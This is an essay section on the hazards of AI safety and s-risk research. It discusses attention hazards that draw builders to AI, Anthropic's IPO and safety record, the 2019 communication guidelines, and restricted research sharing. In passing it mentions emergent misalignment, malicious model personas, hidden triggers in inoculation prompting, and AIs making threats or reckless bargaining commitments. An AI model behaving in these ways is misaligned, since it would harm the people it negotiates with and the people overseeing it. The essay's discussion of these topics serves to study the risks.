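### Warnings that attract builders

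An attention hazard is a danger that grows because someone points to it. An ambitious reader who is warned that machines could soon outthink humanity also learns that whoever builds them first will be rich and powerful. She may fully accept the warning and conclude that a careful person should build the machines before a careless one does, which is the third step of Bostrom's argument about nanotechnology.

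Concern about AI risk shows how this can happen. In an essay on why charities seldom differ enormously in effectiveness, Tomasik guessed that the world spent about $1 million in 2014 working out how to control advanced AI. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest initial public offering ever, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). When the company filed for the offering, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was warning that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, as the Associated Press noted in *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

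People who worried about AI helped to found, fund and staff Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI before he led Anthropic. He and three other Anthropic founders, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists the statement among the company's public warnings. They signed it after starting Anthropic, so their signatures show that the worry didn't stop them from building AI, but don't show that it was why they started.

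Some of Anthropic's early funding came through the s-risk field. In 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) advised the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a new nonprofit that wanted to improve the lives of future generations. Partly on CLR's recommendation, CERR invested in Anthropic, then a recently announced startup. CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* gives neither the amount nor the reasons. In the same review, CLR wrote that its best ideas for reducing s-risks were either indirect, such as building capacity, or not yet robust enough to carry out. An investment in an AI company doesn't fit clearly into either group. It may bring influence and returns, but it also funds more powerful AI.

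Staff also moved to AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the lead researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), left for OpenAI in 2022. In CLR's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022*, he explained that he was mostly forecasting AI progress, which is easier from inside a lab. He joined the policy and governance team, so he was not hired to make models more capable. Others have since left AI companies over safety concerns. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, was resigning because he thought both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety.

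### The statement on Anthropic and the company's reply

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". CAIS had also organised the earlier statement on extinction risk from AI that Anthropic's founders signed. The new statement's signers object that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, yet races to build it first. They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

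Constantin (2026) details the charges in *‘Not a safe AI company’*. CAIS says that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. On this reading, Anthropic's reputation for caution, which is a kind of capacity, has helped it move faster.

More than 1,000 people had signed the statement within a week. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff Tomasik had questioned in 2008, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. People with such different views can agree that they distrust Anthropic, but they are unlikely to agree on what would have happened without it, which the statement doesn't address.

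In October 2026, after the leak of a bill that Anthropic had circulated privately in Congress, Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, asked why anyone should trust the company. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026), Amodei replied that the strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a company that builds AI responsibly at the frontier raises standards for the rest. Anthropic's August risk report also included a section on the benefits of its operating as a frontier company, as the contents list in Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* shows.

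Some developers do appear to be much less careful. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. If the more careful founders had stayed out, their customers and researchers might have gone to companies like these. (Mistral disputes the grading. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), it says the approach penalises open models, and it calls it a risk for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone.)

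But a race to the top should raise standards, and on one measure they fell. The index's reviewers found that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses, joining xAI and Mistral. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes how safety pledges in general could weaken in a cycle, in which looser commitments speed up development and faster development gives every company a reason to loosen its commitments again. One policy area is weak evidence about the whole industry, though, and Meta's overall rank improved from sixth to fourth.

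### Why nobody can settle the counterfactual

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe if no safety-minded company competes at the frontier. Such a company's research and example cut the risk by a quarter, to 15%, but its competition makes everyone hurry, which multiplies the remaining risk. If haste multiplies it by 1.2, the final risk is 18% and the company has helped; if by 1.4, the final risk is 21% and the company has done harm. The break-even multiplier is 1/0.75, or about 1.33. Nobody can estimate either effect precisely enough to say whether Anthropic raises or lowers the risk overall.

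The early worriers' contribution is just as hard to estimate. Tomasik argues that a brilliant founder has no trouble finding venture capital, so an additional dollar often replaces one that somebody else would have given. By that reasoning, Anthropic would have found another investor without CERR, so CERR's investment did little good or harm.

The same reasoning reduces the credit the movement can claim. Tomasik wrote in 2014 that AI safety would probably have gained some momentum without its early advocates, though he credited them with much of the recent attention. In 2017 he added that the field had largely gone mainstream. Anyone who credits the movement with that success but gives it no responsibility for the race to build AI has to explain why its warnings influenced academics but not entrepreneurs.

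This probably applies less to s-risk research, a field of fewer than 50 people. The prospect of astronomical suffering won't help anyone raise billions, and writing that AI might torture should recruit fewer AI builders than writing that it will be immensely powerful. But most s-risk researchers also work on AI, and CLR's advice to CERR shows that they can contribute to the AI race through the same channels as everybody else. Their contribution is presumably small, but so is the good that a field of this size can do, and even a minor harm could outweigh it.

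### Findings with more than one use

An information hazard is a risk that comes from spreading true information. The experiment on emergent misalignment is a mild example. Someone who wants a malicious model could train it to be malicious directly, so the paper was of little use to them. It was much more useful to developers who hadn't known that narrow training could have such wide effects. Researchers can make this comparison before they publish, by asking what new things a hostile reader could do with the paper. If the answer is worrying, they can publish the conclusion and hold back the tools.

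Readers who mean well can also cause harm. *Quotes*, DiGiovanni's collection of recent remarks on how AI safety work might backfire, includes an argument by the researcher Wei Dai about "legible" problems, the ones that company leaders and governments can easily see. Dai argues that these leaders and governments are unlikely to release an AI while a legible problem remains open, so solving it brings the release forward and leaves less time for problems that they can't see and would not delay a release for.

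Dai's concern is existential risk, but his argument also implies that safe Pareto improvements are a better topic for CLR than malicious personas. A company would probably delay releasing a chatbot that enjoys cruelty, because it would be an obvious embarrassment. Few executives would delay one because it might make reckless commitments in a negotiation with another superintelligence. This implication is awkward for CLR because the persona work is much easier for outsiders to follow and has drawn more collaborators. The objection is weaker because Anthropic was working on inoculation prompting anyway, so CLR probably didn't bring any release forward by much.

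In the same collection, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, warns that alignment research might work reasonably well but make people think the problem is closer to being solved than it is, so that they move on to other things. Researchers can guard against this by publishing failures as prominently as successes. The paper on inoculation prompting's hidden triggers is a good model, since some of the people who developed the technique also helped show where it fails.

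### Opponents, patrons and competing causes

Karnofsky thinks it is easier to make enemies in AI than in global health, because whatever someone is trying to do, some coalition wants the exact opposite. He has heard many stories of people who did great safety work but badly annoyed one important person. Taking a public position can also provoke opposition. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company told investors its stance on safety could bring heightened scrutiny and political backlash. A charity with half a dozen researchers is more vulnerable to a hostile funder than a company worth $1.5 trillion is to a hostile government department.

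A cause can also be harmed when its supporters fail. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2022 Annual Report* recounts that the philanthropic arm of FTX, a cryptocurrency company, was briefly a major funder of work on global catastrophic risks. When FTX collapsed that year, journalists began to look into the institutions it had supported, and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *December Newsletter* describes disruption across the field. CLR ran short of money at about the same time, which it attributed to "recent events". It cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts. A group can limit this kind of damage by finding several donors and not letting any one of them speak for the cause. CLR had been slow to find several donors. A year earlier, it had warned that it might face serious difficulties without CERR.

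Winning people over also carries risks. Karnofsky doubts that keeping options open, which capacity builders favor, is a neutral aim in government. A new power passes to whoever holds office next, and that person may have very different aims. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, points to a tension in what safety advocates ask for. A few AI companies are easier to regulate and coordinate than many, but very small groups with great power have a bad historical record. These risks should especially concern s-risk groups, because many of the worst cases in Baumann's typology begin with a powerful agent who wants to do harm. Such groups can reduce the danger by supporting powers that can be used only when several parties agree.

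A movement competes with others for people and attention, even if nobody opposes it. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complains that Anthropic, since its first safety policy, has focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on the harm that current chatbots do, such as through ordinary errors. Tomasik describes the same competition among charities. If 5% of the people who join one cause later move to another, recruiting for the first also helps the second. But people can also move in the other direction, and a very successful campaign can draw them away from better work.

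Suppose a course on s-risks produces five researchers but also diverts ten people who would otherwise have spent their careers helping farm animals. The course does good on balance only if a career on s-risks is worth more than two careers helping farm animals. Someone who is clueless about the value of s-risk work can't make that comparison, so she can't tell whether the course helps. Organisers can partly avoid this problem by recruiting people who would otherwise have taken ordinary jobs, and by asking applicants what else they were considering. CLR's reviewers admitted in 2022 that they had not systematically assessed how much the fellowship changed its alumni's careers.

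### Whether describing worst cases helps people who make threats

A threat works when the person making it knows what the victim dreads and expects the victim to give in. If an essay ranks the outcomes altruists would sacrifice most to avoid, a hostile government or an AI seeking concessions could learn from it exactly what to threaten.

Most of what s-risk researchers publish seems unlikely to help anyone cause harm, though. Everyone knows that people fear torture, and a superintelligent AI could work out the rest itself. Published worst cases would mainly help someone less capable, and only where the idea isn't obvious. A detailed account of which commitments make a threat against altruists credible could add much more than a general typology such as Baumann's, which adds very little. Descriptions of cruel AIs might also end up in future models' training data, alongside the villain stories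 that Vetter and colleagues found, but a small field's essays are few compared with the world's fiction.

Secrecy also hinders defence. A surrogate goal deflects a threat only if the threatener knows that the agent has one. If CLR kept the whole idea secret, no AI developer would build it in and no opponent would aim at the harmless substitute. Researchers therefore have to publish the defence fairly widely, which also reveals the outline of the attack it is meant to deflect.

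### The communication guidelines of 2019

In 2019, people in the field worried more about their own readers than about extortionists. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), one of the organisations that became CLR, wrote rules for public writing on these subjects. In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) worried that readers might turn to violence or try to undermine work against human extinction if they held three beliefs together: that the future will contain more bad than good, that one should maximise expected value even against common-sense morality, and that one should act on one's explicit beliefs literally and inventively.

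Vollmer and colleagues knew of no case in which this had happened. They expected any such attempt to fail or backfire, and plausibly to increase suffering. It would also cost the field its reputation and shut it out of the networks where people work on AI alignment. They made four requests of anyone writing in public:

- Write about practical ways to reduce s-risks, and avoid arguing that the future could be bad overall.
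- Go beyond academic norms of balance by including some of the best arguments on the other side.
- Promote cooperation and compromise between people with different values.
- Use vivid descriptions of suffering only where they are integral to the point, and put them in context.

They don't want anyone to lie. If a writer can't be both cooperative and honest, they want her to choose honesty. They suggest sharing risky documents among researchers without posting them online.

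In return, Nick Beckstead, then at Open Philanthropy, wrote a companion document, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019). He asked people who work on existential risks to acknowledge that the future might contain great suffering even if humanity survives, and to avoid implying that work on the long-term future is only about preventing extinction. The document's endorsers include 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy, Bostrom and MacAskill. The exchange was valuable for a small field because it offered access to senior researchers and large donors, and made a quarrel less likely between people who want a big future and people who fear one.

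Some suffering-focused writers thought the drawbacks were too great. Simon Knutsson asked EAF whether Open Philanthropy had linked a $1 million grant to the guidelines, or had encouraged EAF not to write favourably about the view that the future will be bad overall. Knutsson (2019) reports that Stefan Torges, EAF's co-director, first said he couldn't share further information and then said EAF was not interested in discussing the matter with Knutsson. The refusal left outsiders unable to tell whether a donor had influenced what the group would say in public, though it doesn't prove that there were conditions.

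The first request also makes it harder to learn whether the future will be bad overall, which matters a great deal to someone deciding whether preventing extinction reduces suffering. If the people who know most about this question discuss it only in private documents, a donor trying to work out whether her donation does more good than harm will find mostly optimistic arguments in public.

It is unclear whether the guidelines still apply. EAF meant to reassess them at the end of 2020, but the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) postponed this by a few months in its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. In its next review, after talking to Open Philanthropy, CLR extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022. It promised a more thorough reassessment in 2022, but its reviews of 2022 and 2023 don't mention the guidelines. There seems to be no public announcement that they have ended or been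 renewed, so a newcomer who wants to follow the field's norms would have to ask.

### Sharing research with only a few people

The caution continued after the public commitment ended. In 2022 CLR wrote that drawing attention to s-risks might be harmful, so it left much of its research unpublished. Sharing work with a few trusted people builds capacity with little public exposure, and it would limit several of these harms.

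There is a reason to prefer a moderate number of readers to very few or very many. Suppose each reader independently has a 10% chance of noticing a serious error in a paper and a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the paper.

| Readers | Chance that someone finds the error | Chance that someone misuses the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | 39% |

On these invented figures, nearly all the benefit of scrutiny comes from the first 50 readers, while the danger keeps growing well past that number. But the figures assume that readers catch errors independently, which makes small groups look better at scrutiny than they are. Fifty people who trained together and share the same priorities may all miss the same error, which someone outside the group, such as an economist, might have caught.

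CLR's own reviews describe some of the drawbacks. It conceded that secrecy made it difficult to review its progress coherently in public. In 2021 it had no systematic evaluation of its research, especially by outsiders, and in 2022 it relied on journals, conferences and comments on drafts for feedback. Careful communication also left it with few ways to reach newcomers. In 2022 its staff had individual contact with more than 150 potential contributors and thought perhaps five to ten of them could become really valuable members of the community. They expected growth to stay slow unless they found a way to reach more people within effective altruism.

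Knowledge that only a few people have is also easy to lose. By the end of 2022, Kokotajlo and his colleague Emery Cooper had many ideas they hadn't written up, and Kokotajlo had already left. Three more staff members left in 2023. In his review of that year, Clifton wrote that most of the work on how AIs might rush into dangerous commitments was not public, and that CLR had built up a lot of "research debt". Part of that debt was probably unfinished writing rather than deliberate secrecy, but successors would lack the results either way.

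Publishing doesn't guarantee scrutiny either. In 2022, CLR posted a series of essays on preventing conflict between AIs to a public forum, and by its own account they didn't get much engagement. When it later turned to experiments that outsiders could judge, it got far more attention, including from AI companies. The subject probably mattered as much as the openness, since any machine learning researcher can rerun an experiment on a language model, while few people feel able to review a theory of threats between superintelligences.

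Restricted sharing is therefore best suited to a narrow set of work, such as methods for making threats credible or tools that would mainly speed up AI development. Sharing the conditions for using an intervention, records of past mistakes and the reasons for investing in an AI company carries much less risk, and outsiders need this information to judge whether capacity is doing good. Some work is useful only if people outside the organization read it. For 2024, for example, CLR planned to draft a manual advising the people who oversee advanced AI systems on how to keep those systems from locking in catastrophic bargaining policies. Most of those people work at companies that CLR doesn't control.
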